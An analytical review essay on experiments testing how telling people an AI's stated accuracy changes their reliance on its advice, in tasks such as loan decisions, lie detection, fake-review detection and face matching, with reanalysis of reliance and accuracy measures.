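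The second and third experiments also varied the accuracy that people observed. In the second, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model was right on 55% or 100% of the dates. In the third, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty dates. For the last twenty, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct.

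| Experiment | Stated figures | Observed accuracy | Did the stated figure still matter after feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | none, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | Yes, but less |
| Second | 60%, 90% | 55% | No significant effect |
| Second | 60%, 90% | 100% | Yes |
| Third | 50%, 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

The two results for an observed accuracy of 55% seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too small to produce a detectable effect and that the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough. The advice in the second half was also better in the third experiment (80% correct, against 55%), which may have made a difference. In that experiment, people clearly followed the model more after seeing it do well, whichever figure they had read.

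If the cases are typical, a 90% accurate model will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so an observed accuracy of 80% is only weak evidence against the 90% claim. Getting 11 out of 20 right is much stronger evidence, because a 90% accurate model would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tries. Participants in the second experiment were therefore right to stop giving the claim much weight.

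People were less reasonable when the model was right every time. A model with 60% accuracy would get twenty out of twenty right only about four times in 100,000, so the results people saw on screen all but ruled out the 60% figure. Yet those who had read that figure still followed the model less than those who had read 90%. Apparently, an accuracy figure that is much too low can keep discouraging people from following a model even after they have seen strong evidence against the figure.

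Rechkemmer and Yin found the same pattern with observed accuracies of 55% and 95%. After feedback, a higher stated accuracy made people switch more only if the model had done well. Observed accuracy affected switching about four times as much as stated accuracy did (0.75 versus 0.19 standard deviations).

### More following, but of which advice?

All these results measure how often people followed the model. Yin and colleagues don't report separately how often participants followed its correct and incorrect predictions, or how accurate participants' final answers were at each stated accuracy level. The researchers must have had the data, since they paid bonuses for correct final answers.

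The agreement fraction doesn't show how final accuracy changed, for the same reason as in the ten-review example. The 2.9 extra points of agreement in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment could have changed final accuracy by anything from a 2.9-point loss to a 2.9-point gain. In that half of the task, participants were right 53.6% of the time on their own, and the model was right 55% of the time. By the formula for uniform switching, 5.5 points more switching would have raised participants' accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

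*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives an example of people following more of an AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the researchers varied how they presented its advice, not its stated accuracy. Between two of the study's conditions, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the share of incorrect advice they followed rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Overall agreement rose by about nine percentage points, but the gap between the two rates, which measures how well people told good advice from bad, grew by only about one. Yin and colleagues' published results don't show whether their participants responded to the high accuracy figures in the same way or were more selective.

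Participants' final accuracy at each stated accuracy level would have been useful, but it wouldn't have shown whether they used the advice better or only followed it more, since uniform switching to a better model also raises accuracy. Suppose participants were right about 63% of the time unaided, as Rechkemmer and Yin's were in the second half of their task, where the model was also 80% accurate. Each ten-point increase in uniform switching would then add about 1.7 correct decisions in 100.

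The same problem affects an experiment that did look at accuracy. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked people to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. They concluded that knowing the AI's accuracy made people agree with it more and get more answers right. But people without help recognised only 52% of the generated faces and 66% of the real ones, and Boyd and colleagues describe recent detectors as better than humans at this task, so people can improve just by deferring more often.

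That is still a benefit, because nearly everyone would have done better, on average, by switching to the model's prediction every time they disagreed with it. The charts in Yin and colleagues' paper show that no group in the first experiment switched in more than about 60% of disagreements, even after feedback. By Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, most participants who had the feedback were still relying on the model too little. The stated accuracies of 90% and 95% were too high for these dates but moved people in a useful direction, while the stated 60% was too low and didn't move them that way.

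Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people an AI's test accuracy might help when they misjudge how often it is right. Yin and colleagues' experiments support the idea that people use such a figure, at least until they have their own results to go by. Testing whether it also helps them choose when to follow the advice requires experiments that measure reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately, as *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) did with RAIR and RSR.

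## Loan predictions: scoring correct and incorrect advice separately

He and colleagues tested the effect of telling people that an AI was 75% accurate as they decided whether to accept or reject loan applications. They recruited 316 people from an online panel and analysed the decisions of 281, leaving out 33 who finished too quickly and two who failed an attention check. Each participant saw ten applications, with details such as the applicant's income, the loan amount and whether there was a credit history, and made a decision on each before and after seeing the AI's advice. Participants earned a 10 pence bonus for each correct final decision.

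The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group (87 people) saw only the AI's advice. The second (92) also read that the AI was 75% accurate. The third (102) also read an analogy explaining that figure, such as a comparison with the reliability of a five-day weather forecast. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, slightly below the stated 75%.

In a pilot, twenty people judged the same applications without advice and got only 43% right. A coin toss would have done better; half the applications deserved approval. The researchers had deliberately included cases that a simple statistical model found hard, and people got only 20% of those right, against 68% of the easy ones. A typical participant could therefore have gone from 43% to 70% by following all the advice.

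### No measurable effect at 75%

The accuracy figure had no statistically significant effect on the agreement fraction, the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR. Final accuracy was 54% with advice alone and 55% with advice and the figure, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.345). Trust ratings did not differ significantly either.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, though, because He and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a moderate one (an η² of about 0.06). In the speed-dating experiment, accuracy figures ranging up to 95% had an effect of about that size on switching, and people who saw a 70% figure behaved much like people who saw none. Any response to a 75% figure was likely to be smaller.

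Final accuracy is an even less sensitive test. Under the formula for uniform switching, ten extra points of switching would have raised it by only 2.7 points, which is less than the margin of error of about four points on the difference between the two groups. He and colleagues also don't report each group's average RAIR and RSR, so the published results can't show whether the accuracy figure moved the two ratios slightly in opposite directions.

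Participants who saw no figure may also have assumed that the AI was right about three times in four, in which case the others learned nothing new from the 75% figure. He et al. avoided 90% and 95% so that people wouldn't follow the AI simply because it was almost sure to earn them the bonus. Those were the levels at which the speed-dating participants responded, so we don't know how a 95% figure would have changed RAIR and RSR on these loans.

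### Errors of both kinds

Across all three groups, participants got 52% of their final decisions right. Their errors were split almost equally between following incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. That sounds balanced, but the AI gave more than twice as much correct advice as incorrect advice. For an average participant, the ten decisions work out like this:

| | Correct advice (7) | Incorrect advice (3) |
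|---|---|---|
| Followed | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Rejected | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Participants' final decisions therefore matched 65% of the correct advice and 79% of the incorrect advice. Much of the agreement with incorrect advice is coincidence. Someone who is right 43% of the time starts with the wrong answer in 57% of cases, so they would agree with about 1.7 of the three incorrect recommendations before seeing them. RAIR and RSR exclude cases where the participant already agreed with the advice.

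He et al. report both ratios for participants with high, medium and low numeracy (ease with numbers). RAIR ranged from 35% to 41% and RSR from 35% to 44%, so each group accepted fewer than half of the AI's useful corrections and gave up more than half of the right answers that the AI contradicted. Taken at face value, discrimination was between −16 and −30 points.

The RSR figures are too coarse to support such a harsh verdict. RSR counts incorrect advice only when it contradicts a correct first answer, and each participant received just three pieces of incorrect advice. If first answers were as accurate as in the pilot, about 19% of participants would have had no such case, and another 42% would have had exactly one, so their RSR could only be 0% or 100%. The paper doesn't explain how it scored participants with no such case, and if it counted them as zero, the average is too low.

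Final accuracy is a more reliable check. Participants switched in roughly 42% of disagreements. If they had switched without regard to who was right, their final accuracy would have been about 54% by the formula. It was 52%, so they seem to have chosen when to switch about as well as chance, or slightly worse.

The type of error depended on the loan application. On the one that most people got right, 79% of the errors came from following incorrect advice. On the one that most people got wrong, 66% came from rejecting correct advice. This is partly because people who start with the right answer can only end up wrong by switching from it. But it also means that more switching would have helped on some applications and hurt on others.

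### People who trust automation more

He and colleagues also asked participants how far they trust automated systems in general, which is called propensity to trust. It was clearly related to how people used the advice, unlike the stated accuracy. The table gives its correlations in this experiment and in a second one with 248 new participants.

| Correlation with propensity to trust | First experiment | Second experiment |
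|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| RAIR | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| RSR | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Final accuracy | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its useful corrections but also gave up more of their own right answers. Their final accuracy was still higher, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. The formula for uniform switching predicts this trade-off.

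Each person's RAIR rested on about four decisions and their RSR on only about one, and a measure that noisy will usually correlate more weakly with anything. RAIR's stronger correlation therefore doesn't mean that trusting people were also more discerning. Both correlations are modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation in people's RAIR rankings and 3% in their RSR rankings. In the second experiment, the correlations had the same signs, but neither was statistically significant.

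The direction of cause is also uncertain. In the first experiment, participants answered the trust questions after judging the loans, so frequently following the AI may have led them to report more trust.

### Explaining the percentage

If people ignore a stated accuracy because they don't grasp what 75% means, a better explanation should help. Earlier research on medical risks found that familiar comparisons can make percentages easier to understand, so He and colleagues compared the AI's accuracy with the reliability of five-day weather forecasts, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against COVID-19 or the punctuality of French trains.

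Participants who saw an analogy got 48% of their final decisions right, significantly fewer than the other groups. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made the AI's mistakes more vivid, so that participants felt it was riskier to follow the AI than to trust their own answers. One participant wrote that they considered weather forecasts mostly wrong and had thought the same of the system.

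The explanation is hard to confirm because none of the reliance measures differed significantly between the groups. The analogy group may instead have had worse first answers by chance. He and colleagues don't report how accurate the first answers were in each group, which would show whether this happened.

People who knew the subject of an analogy very well rated the analogy 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness, while those who didn't know the subject at all rated it 2.1. People who knew the subject well also felt they understood the system better, but they did not rely on the system differently. Of the 57 people who criticised the analogies, 14 said the percentage had been clear enough without one.

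In the second experiment, participants each judged three sets of four applications, with a different analogy for each set. They were far less familiar with French trains (1.7 on a six-point scale) than with weather forecasts (5.1), yet no measure of reliance differed significantly between the analogies. Everyone saw the 75% figure with an analogy, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of the figure itself. It also gave only weak evidence about RSR, because the AI made just one error in each set.

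Numeracy made no significant difference either. In the first experiment's analogy group, it didn't correlate with any reliance measure. Across all participants, the least numerate quarter got 55% of decisions right and the most numerate quarter 50%, but that gap could well be due to chance (p = 0.25). Participants rated their own numeracy highly, averaging 4.5 out of 6, so the experiment may have included few people who struggle with percentages. Still, it seems unlikely that most participants failed to follow the AI because they misunderstood the number.

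In *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis that includes the loan experiments, He (2025) warns of the opposite danger, that analogies can lead people to over-rely on an AI by giving them the illusion that they understand it. That warning comes from his work on explaining an AI's reasoning, whereas the loan analogies explained only its overall accuracy.

### Do people overrate their own skill?

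He and colleagues think the null result most likely arose because participants overrated themselves and so saw little reason to defer to a 75% accurate AI. The pilot supports this, since people without advice got only 43% right, yet participants in the main experiment kept their own answer in about 58% of disagreements with the AI. They also cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in which people could not judge how accurately they assessed risks, including loan risks.

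But the researchers never asked participants to estimate their own accuracy. The 43% is also less damning than it looks, because several of the applications were chosen for being hard, and most people got those wrong. A participant with a realistic view of their skill on ordinary loan applications could still have been overconfident about these ten.

Participants may also have paid little attention to the accuracy figure. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to judge eight loan requests and say what had mattered most to them. Participants ranked the details of the loan first, explanations of the AI's prediction second, and information about the AI last. That last category combined the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, so the ranking doesn't show how much the accuracy figure alone mattered.

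*Knowing About Knowing* comes closer to a test, because its 249 participants did estimate their own performance. They answered multiple-choice logic questions in batches of six, with an AI that was right on four of each six. After each batch they guessed how many they had got right with the AI's help. The table shows how they used its advice in the first batch:

| | Underestimated themselves | Estimated correctly | Overestimated themselves |
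|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| RSR | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people who overrate their competence discount AI advice they should have accepted. The low switch fraction and RAIR fit that description, but the low RSR doesn't, because people who simply trusted themselves too much should have been good at keeping their right answers when the AI was wrong. However, RSR is an even coarser measure here than in the loan experiment, because each batch had only two incorrect pieces of advice.

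The comparison is also partly circular. Suppose two people each guess that they got four questions right, but one got three and the other got five. The first counts as overestimating and the second as underestimating. The person who got three is also likely to have handled the advice worse, since that is one way to get a low score. Some of the pattern in the table would therefore appear even if people's opinion of themselves had no influence on their reliance.

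Because the guesses came after the advice, they also reflect more than people's view of their own skill. In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), the confidence of people who asked an AI for advice matched their accuracy less closely. In a second experiment, people who merely saw the advice showed no such effect.

Changing people's view of themselves would be a stronger test, and half the participants in the logic experiment went through a tutorial meant to do this. It consisted of four practice questions, with the correct answer and an explanation whenever they were wrong. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error in their guesses fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. The effect on reliance depended on how people had started:

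| | RAIR before and after | RSR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Had overestimated themselves | 24% → 36% | 29% → 52% |
| Had underestimated themselves | 68% → 45% | 72% → 30% |

The improvements in the first row did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance, but the declines in the second row did. The researchers suggest that people who had underestimated themselves became overconfident, or lost trust in the AI after seeing it make mistakes.

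Regression to the mean could also explain the change. People who do unusually well or badly on six questions will tend to be closer to average on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The comparison with participants who had no tutorial avoids this problem, and it showed no significant effect of the tutorial on any measure of reliance or accuracy in the second batch.

The best evidence that overconfidence makes people rely too little on AI advice is still the confidence training by Ma and colleagues. They point out that the logic tutorial addressed how well people thought they had done overall, whereas people have to decide case by case whether to take advice. The confidence training reduced only the rejection of correct advice, so overconfidence can explain at most the half of the loan participants' errors that came from rejecting the AI when it was right.

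## Lie detection: disclosing that an AI is weak

The AI in the loan experiment was much more accurate than the people it advised, so they had little to lose by following it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people learn that an AI is no better than they are, or worse. Their 545 American participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, such as a famous mountaineer. Only the real one has to answer the panel's questions truthfully.

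Each participant read five transcripts, and for each one picked the contestant they believed and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's pick for each transcript and submitted either the AI's pick or their own. They earned $3 if their final pick was correct on one transcript drawn at random. They got no feedback while they were deciding.

The AI's picks came from GPT-4, which had identified the real person in 74 of 132 transcripts (56%). The researchers made three sets of five transcripts, in which the AI was right once (20%), twice (40%) or three times (60%), and gave each participant one set. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the 20% AI was worse than chance and the 40% AI only slightly better. Half the participants read how many of the five picks were correct, as a count and a percentage, and saw a reminder beside every pick. The other half knew only that an AI had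 also made guesses.

### Worse than people expected

| AI's accuracy | Switched without the figure | Switched with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

These are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant had already picked the same contestant as the AI, so they are lower than the switch fraction. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report how often the two disagreed. A random guess among three contestants would differ from the AI's pick two thirds of the time, and participants' first picks were only slightly better than random (35% correct). So the switch fractions were probably about one and a half times the rates in the table, or 32–37% without the figure and 20%, 26% and 34% with it.

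Participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy switched to its answer about equally often however accurate it was, so they apparently couldn't tell from its picks when it was mostly wrong. Disclosing an accuracy of 20% or 40% cut switching by almost nine percentage points, after adjustment for participants' confidence and how hard they found the transcripts (p < 0.01 for both). Disclosing 60% made no significant difference. Disclosing accuracy can therefore reduce reliance as well as increase it.

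The researchers think this happened because people already expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time. In the groups that weren't told the AI's accuracy, the median participant thought it had got three of the five transcripts right, whichever AI they had. Figures of 20% and 40% were therefore lower than people expected, while 60% matched what they expected.

Participants gave these estimates after deciding whether to switch, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly to justify their choice. To check this, the researchers recruited extra groups of about 30 people who gave their estimates before seeing any of the AI's picks, and paid them $1.50 if they were right. Their median estimate was again three out of five. In the main groups that weren't shown the AI's accuracy figure, participants were four percentage points more likely to switch for each additional correct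 pick they expected from the AI.

People's expectations of an AI may also affect whether they ask for its advice. In a lie-detection experiment by von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), only 31% of participants who could request an AI's prediction did so, but most of those then followed it. Participants didn't know that the AI was 67% accurate. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants' willingness to use it depended partly on how well they expected it to do.

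None of the three AIs in the game-show experiment did better than people expected, so we can't tell from it whether a surprisingly high accuracy figure would have increased switching. The speed-dating results suggest that it might, since only the 90% and 95% figures made people follow the model more. That would make sense if they had also assumed an accuracy of 60% or 70%, but nobody asked them what they assumed.

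### Did disclosure make people more accurate?

| AI's accuracy | Figure shown? | First picks correct | Final picks correct | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 37.5% | −2.3 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

(The paper prints the change in the second row as a gain of 0.4, but its own rates give a loss.)

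With the weakest AI, people who weren't told its accuracy became five points less accurate after seeing its advice, a statistically significant loss. People who were told showed no such loss. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the AI made people less accurate and that disclosure prevented this. But both groups finished at about 25% accuracy. The informed group had started almost five points lower, which must be chance, because nobody had seen an accuracy figure when they made their first picks.

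The lower start still matters, because people kept most of their first picks. If the informed group had switched as often as the other group, regardless of who was right, its final accuracy would have been about three points lower than the other group's. It was only 0.4 points lower, so disclosure probably raised the informed group's accuracy by a little under three points. This is a rough estimate, since the margin of error on the difference in final accuracy is almost six points.

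Switching less often explains only about one of those points. Switching uniformly to a weaker AI's answers lowers a user's accuracy, but these participants were not much better than the AI. Across both groups, 28% of first picks were correct, compared with 20% for the AI. By the formula for uniform switching, cutting the switch fraction from 32% to 20% would have raised accuracy by about one point.

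The 40% AI gives a cleaner test of whether disclosure helps people choose when to switch. Participants' first picks were right 41% of the time, about as often as the AI, so switching at the same rate on every answer should not have changed their accuracy, whatever that rate was. Accuracy fell about two points among people who weren't told the AI's accuracy and rose about two among those who were, and the informed group finished 6.5 points higher (p = 0.049). If this difference is real, disclosure helped people choose when to switch. Perhaps people who doubt an AI follow it only when they are least sure of their own answer, since participants did switch more often when they were less confident.

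The experiment shows that disclosure reduced reliance on the weaker AIs, but it is only weak evidence that disclosure made people more selective. The difference between the two changes was not significant (p = 0.09), and the test treated each person's five decisions as if five different people had made them, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. The main results also don't separate switches to correct picks from switches to incorrect ones. Final accuracy doesn't reveal this either, because with three contestants, some switches replaced one wrong pick with another.

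### Not following the best AI enough

The 60% accurate AI raised participants' accuracy by about ten points, to about 47%, whether or not they were told how accurate it was. Always following its advice would have raised their accuracy to 60%, more than doubling the gain. With a $3 prize, the remaining gap of about 13 points was worth about 40 cents per person.

Half of them had read the AI's exact accuracy, and the other half expected about the same on average, but they overestimated their own accuracy. On average, they were 60% confident in their first picks, but only 37% of those picks were correct. Someone who thinks they are as accurate as the AI has no particular reason to switch to its answer, even after learning that it is right 60% of the time.

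Participants with the 20% AI were even more overconfident. Only 28% of their first picks were correct, which is worse than random guessing, but their confidence was between 62% and 65%, depending on the group. They also rated their transcripts as no harder than other participants rated theirs. The transcripts that misled the AI apparently misled people too, without their realizing it.

This overlap also makes the three AIs hard to compare. Each came with its own five transcripts, so a difference between the 20% and 60% groups could come from the AI's accuracy or from the transcripts. Comparing people with and without the accuracy figure avoids this problem because both groups read the same transcripts, but each comparison still uses only five.

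### A figure for these five cases

The accuracy figure participants read was the AI's score on the same transcripts they were judging. A vendor can't provide such a figure, because calculating it requires knowing the right answers to the cases users are about to decide.

A vendor would instead have disclosed GPT-4's accuracy on all 132 transcripts, which was 56%. That figure would have been the same for all three groups and close to what they already expected, so it would probably not have protected the people given the set on which the AI was right only once. Such sets aren't especially rare, since an AI that is right 56% of the time will get at most one transcript right in about 12% of sets of five.

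The experiment therefore shows what disclosure can do when the stated accuracy exactly matches the AI's accuracy on the cases people see. A test-set figure could have a similar effect if the AI were weak in general and the test resembled the cases people face. But people can't tell from a test-set figure when a normally decent AI is doing badly on a run of cases.

Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend disclosure partly because they worry that malicious groups could offer poor lie detectors that seem to help but let falsehoods through. Disclosing such a tool's true accuracy might well put people off using it, but its makers would have no reason to do so unless forced.

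### Telling people that an AI is strong

Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, reports how often people followed correct and incorrect advice from an AI. The AI classified 87% of the reviews correctly, while people without help got 51% right. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdict on each review, and another also read that the AI's accuracy was approximately 87%.

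| | Verdict only | Verdict and 87% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts followed | 65.1% | 81.1% |
| Incorrect verdicts followed | 60.0% | 69.8% |
| Gap (points) | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Correct final decisions | 61.9% | 74.6% |

Participants saw the verdict together with the review, without answering first, so nobody can calculate RAIR and RSR from these data.

Seeing the accuracy figure made people follow correct verdicts 16 points more often and incorrect ones ten points more often. The gap between the two rates more than doubled, and it was statistically significant only in the group that saw the figure. This is what would be expected if disclosure helped people tell good advice from bad. It also fits Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, which found that people made this distinction better with the accuracy figure than with the heatmap.

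However, a significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in the other don't show that the two gaps differ. The AI was wrong on only 13% of reviews, or about 200 decisions in each group, so the six-point widening of the gap has a margin of error of about ten points and could easily be due to chance.

Even if the widening is real, it accounts for little of the improvement in accuracy. The figure led to an increase of about 15 points in the share of verdicts that people followed. If that increase had been the same for correct and incorrect verdicts, accuracy would have gone up by about 11 points. It went up by almost 13, so nearly nine tenths of the gain came from people more often following an AI that was much more accurate than they were.

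These participants still relied on the AI too little by the strategy-graded standard, since always following it would have given them 87% accuracy. Overconfidence is a less likely reason here than in the game-show experiment, because when participants across all the groups estimated how many reviews they had judged correctly, about 40% guessed too low and only 18% too high.

### False figures, from 50% to 70%

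Lai and Tan also showed other groups the same verdicts with false accuracy figures. For these groups, they report only how often people followed the AI and how accurate their final decisions were. But if C is the share of correct verdicts that people followed and I is the share of incorrect ones, then:

Share of all verdicts followed = 0.87C + 0.13I

Final accuracy = 0.87C + 0.13(1 − I)

Solving the two equations gives C and I for every group. The results below are rounded. For the two groups whose rates the paper reports, the method gives values within a point of the published ones.

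| Accuracy shown | All verdicts followed | Correct verdicts followed | Incorrect verdicts followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| 50%, also as a frequency | 66.8% | 68% | 57% | 12 |
| 50% | 74.5% | 76% | 67% | 9 |
| 60%, also as a frequency | 74.3% | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| 60% | 76.9% | 79% | 66% | 12 |
| 70% | 78.6% | 79% | 75% | 5 |
| 87% | 79.6% | 81% | 70% | 11 |

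Whether people were given an accuracy figure mattered more than how high it was. Telling them the AI's true accuracy, 87%, made them follow its advice 15 points more often, and falsely telling them it was 50% accurate made them follow it 10 points more often. The false figure also made people more accurate (70.1%, against 61.9% with no figure), because the AI was much better than the figure implied.

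The gap between correct and incorrect verdicts ranges from five to 12 points and shows no relation to the accuracy figure people read. Each gap has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance alone could produce this variation. The wide gap in the 87% group is therefore weak evidence that the figure helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

### Why 50% encouraged people and 20% put them off

These results don't fit well with the explanation based on expectations. If people expect an AI to be right about 60% of the time, a stated accuracy of 50% should make them follow it less, but in the hotel-review experiment they followed it more. Lai and Tan didn't ask participants what accuracy they expected. Participants may have expected less than 60% from an AI that judges reviews, but they are unlikely to have expected less than 50%.

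The wording may explain part of the difference. Participants in the game-show experiment read a count as well as a percentage. When Lai and Tan added a count to the 50% figure, saying the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times", the figure lost most of its effect. A count may make it easier to see that an AI is often wrong, whereas "an accuracy of approximately 50%" may sound like a technical specification. But adding a count to the 60% figure reduced how often participants followed the AI by less than three points, so a count doesn't always have much effect.

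The figures also differ in how bad they look. Most people will see that an AI that is right one time in five is a poor guide, even if they are not used to percentages, but to see that 50% is worthless they have to remember that there are only two possible answers. Nobody has shown the same people both kinds of figure in both tasks, which would help separate these explanations.

### A weak and a strong AI compared

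*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, which gave people either a weak or a strong lie detector. The analysis covered 373 people, who each judged ten written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Half the accounts contained lies. An invented AI gave a verdict on each account, and participants were told that it was either 54% or 89% accurate, which roughly matched how often its verdicts were correct.

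People followed the AI with 89% accuracy more than the one with 54%. The more accurate AI also gave better advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated accuracy from the effect of the advice itself. Every group was given an accuracy figure, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the 54% figure made people follow the AI less or the 89% figure made them follow it more.

As in the game-show experiment, people lost much of the benefit of the more accurate AI. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that people with the high-accuracy AI had a detection rate of 76%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. People with the weaker AI did about as well as that AI alone. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), in which the loss was even greater. An algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy, but when people could adjust or overrule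 its verdicts, accuracy fell to chance.

Some participants may not have taken in the figure. After the task, Loconte and colleagues asked them to pick the AI's accuracy from six options, and excluded 52 people who got it wrong, about one in eight of those who had passed an earlier attention check. The published results therefore describe people who remembered the figure, and the effect of disclosure on ordinary users could be smaller.

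## Face matching: one system labelled 95% accurate, 70% accurate or not at all

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a single system and changed only its label, unlike Loconte and colleagues. Yin and colleagues had also changed only the label, with speed dates, but Kokje and colleagues report people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

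In the first experiment, 94 people from German universities took part for course credit. Each looked at 192 pairs of photographs of men's faces and decided whether both showed the same man, which was true of half the pairs. The advice came from Facenet, an openly available face-recognition model that was right on about 93% of these pairs.

The pairs came in four blocks of 48. Participants had no advice in one block. In the other three, they saw Facenet's verdict ("match" or "mismatch") with a label that gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. They believed each label belonged to a different system. The researchers rotated the blocks so that every pair appeared under every label for some participants. The 95% label was close to Facenet's true accuracy, and the 70% label was 23 points too low.

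As in the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. But there were only two possible answers, so a correct decision means that the participant either followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice.

### What the 70% label changed

Kokje and colleagues analysed the decisions with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the odds of a correct decision. Odds are the number of correct decisions for every incorrect one, so 95% correct means odds of 19 to 1. The model also allows for some participants being better at the task and some pairs being harder. For the 95% and 70% labels, its estimate is a multiplication:

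Odds of a correct decision = 19.00 × 0.83 (with the 70% label) × 0.14 (with incorrect advice) × 1.74 (with both)

The figure of 19.00 applies to correct advice under the 95% label. The odds were 0.83 times as high under the 70% label, so people rejected correct advice slightly more often.

The 1.74 is the interaction, which measures how much the 70% label's effect differed between incorrect and correct advice. The label's whole effect on decisions with incorrect advice is 0.83 × 1.74 = 1.44, so the odds of a correct decision were 44% higher than under the 95% label. For the unknown label, the same calculation is 0.96 × 1.61 = 1.55, so the odds were 55% higher.

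For a typical participant and a typical pair, the odds convert into these percentages:

| Label | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 27.3% |
| 70% | 94.0% | 20.7% |
| Unknown | 94.8% | 19.6% |

The 70% label would have slightly reduced a typical participant's correct decisions, even though it cut over-reliance by almost seven points and raised under-reliance by only one. Facenet gave correct advice almost 13 times as often as incorrect advice, so the small rise in under-reliance affected many more decisions. In a block of 48 pairs, a typical participant would have lost about 0.4 correct decisions by rejecting good advice and gained about 0.2 by rejecting bad advice.

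These differences may also be due to chance. Comparing three labels two at a time takes three tests, which makes a chance finding more likely, so Kokje and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which triples the smallest of the three p-values. This raised the p-value for the difference between the 95% and 70% labels on correct advice from 0.022 to 0.066. After correction, no two labels differed significantly for correct or incorrect advice.

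The interactions were significant, though (p = 0.019 for the 70% label and p = 0.045 for the unknown label). This is possible because an interaction compares a label's effect when the advice was correct with its effect when the advice was incorrect. The two effects went in opposite directions, so the difference between them was larger than either alone. Kokje and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no significant interaction, which contradicts their results. They may have meant the pairwise comparisons.

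The evidence on incorrect advice is limited, because Facenet was wrong on only 14 pairs. Each participant saw three or four errors per label, which gives about 330 decisions per label, compared with almost 4,200 for correct advice. Eleven of the 14 pairs came from a set of Arab faces, while 88% of the participants were white, and people tend to be worse at matching faces of another race. All three labels appeared with the same 14 pairs, so the choice of pairs doesn't bias the comparison between labels, but other errors might have produced a different result.

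Participants were about 19 points less accurate when the advice was incorrect, and did worse than they did in the block without advice. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial over-reliance, but some of the drop probably occurred because the pairs that Facenet got wrong were also hard for people.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Applied to advice, sensitivity (d′) is how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and the criterion (c) reflects their general readiness to accept advice of either kind. If H is the share of correct advice that they follow and F is the share of incorrect advice that they follow, then:

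d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who follows 84% of correct advice and 16% of incorrect advice therefore has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If they become more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it, c falls below zero and d′ stays at 2. If c fell to −1, they would follow 98% of correct advice and 50% of incorrect advice.

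The gap between the two rates, which is the simple measure of discrimination, would shrink from 68 points to 48 in this example. It shrinks because the person already follows most of the correct advice and has little room to follow more. The same problem arises with Facenet's advice, since participants followed about 95% of it when it was correct. Applying the formulas to the typical rates gives:

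| Label | Gap (points) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68 | 2.25 | −0.52 |
| 70% | 73 | 2.38 | −0.37 |
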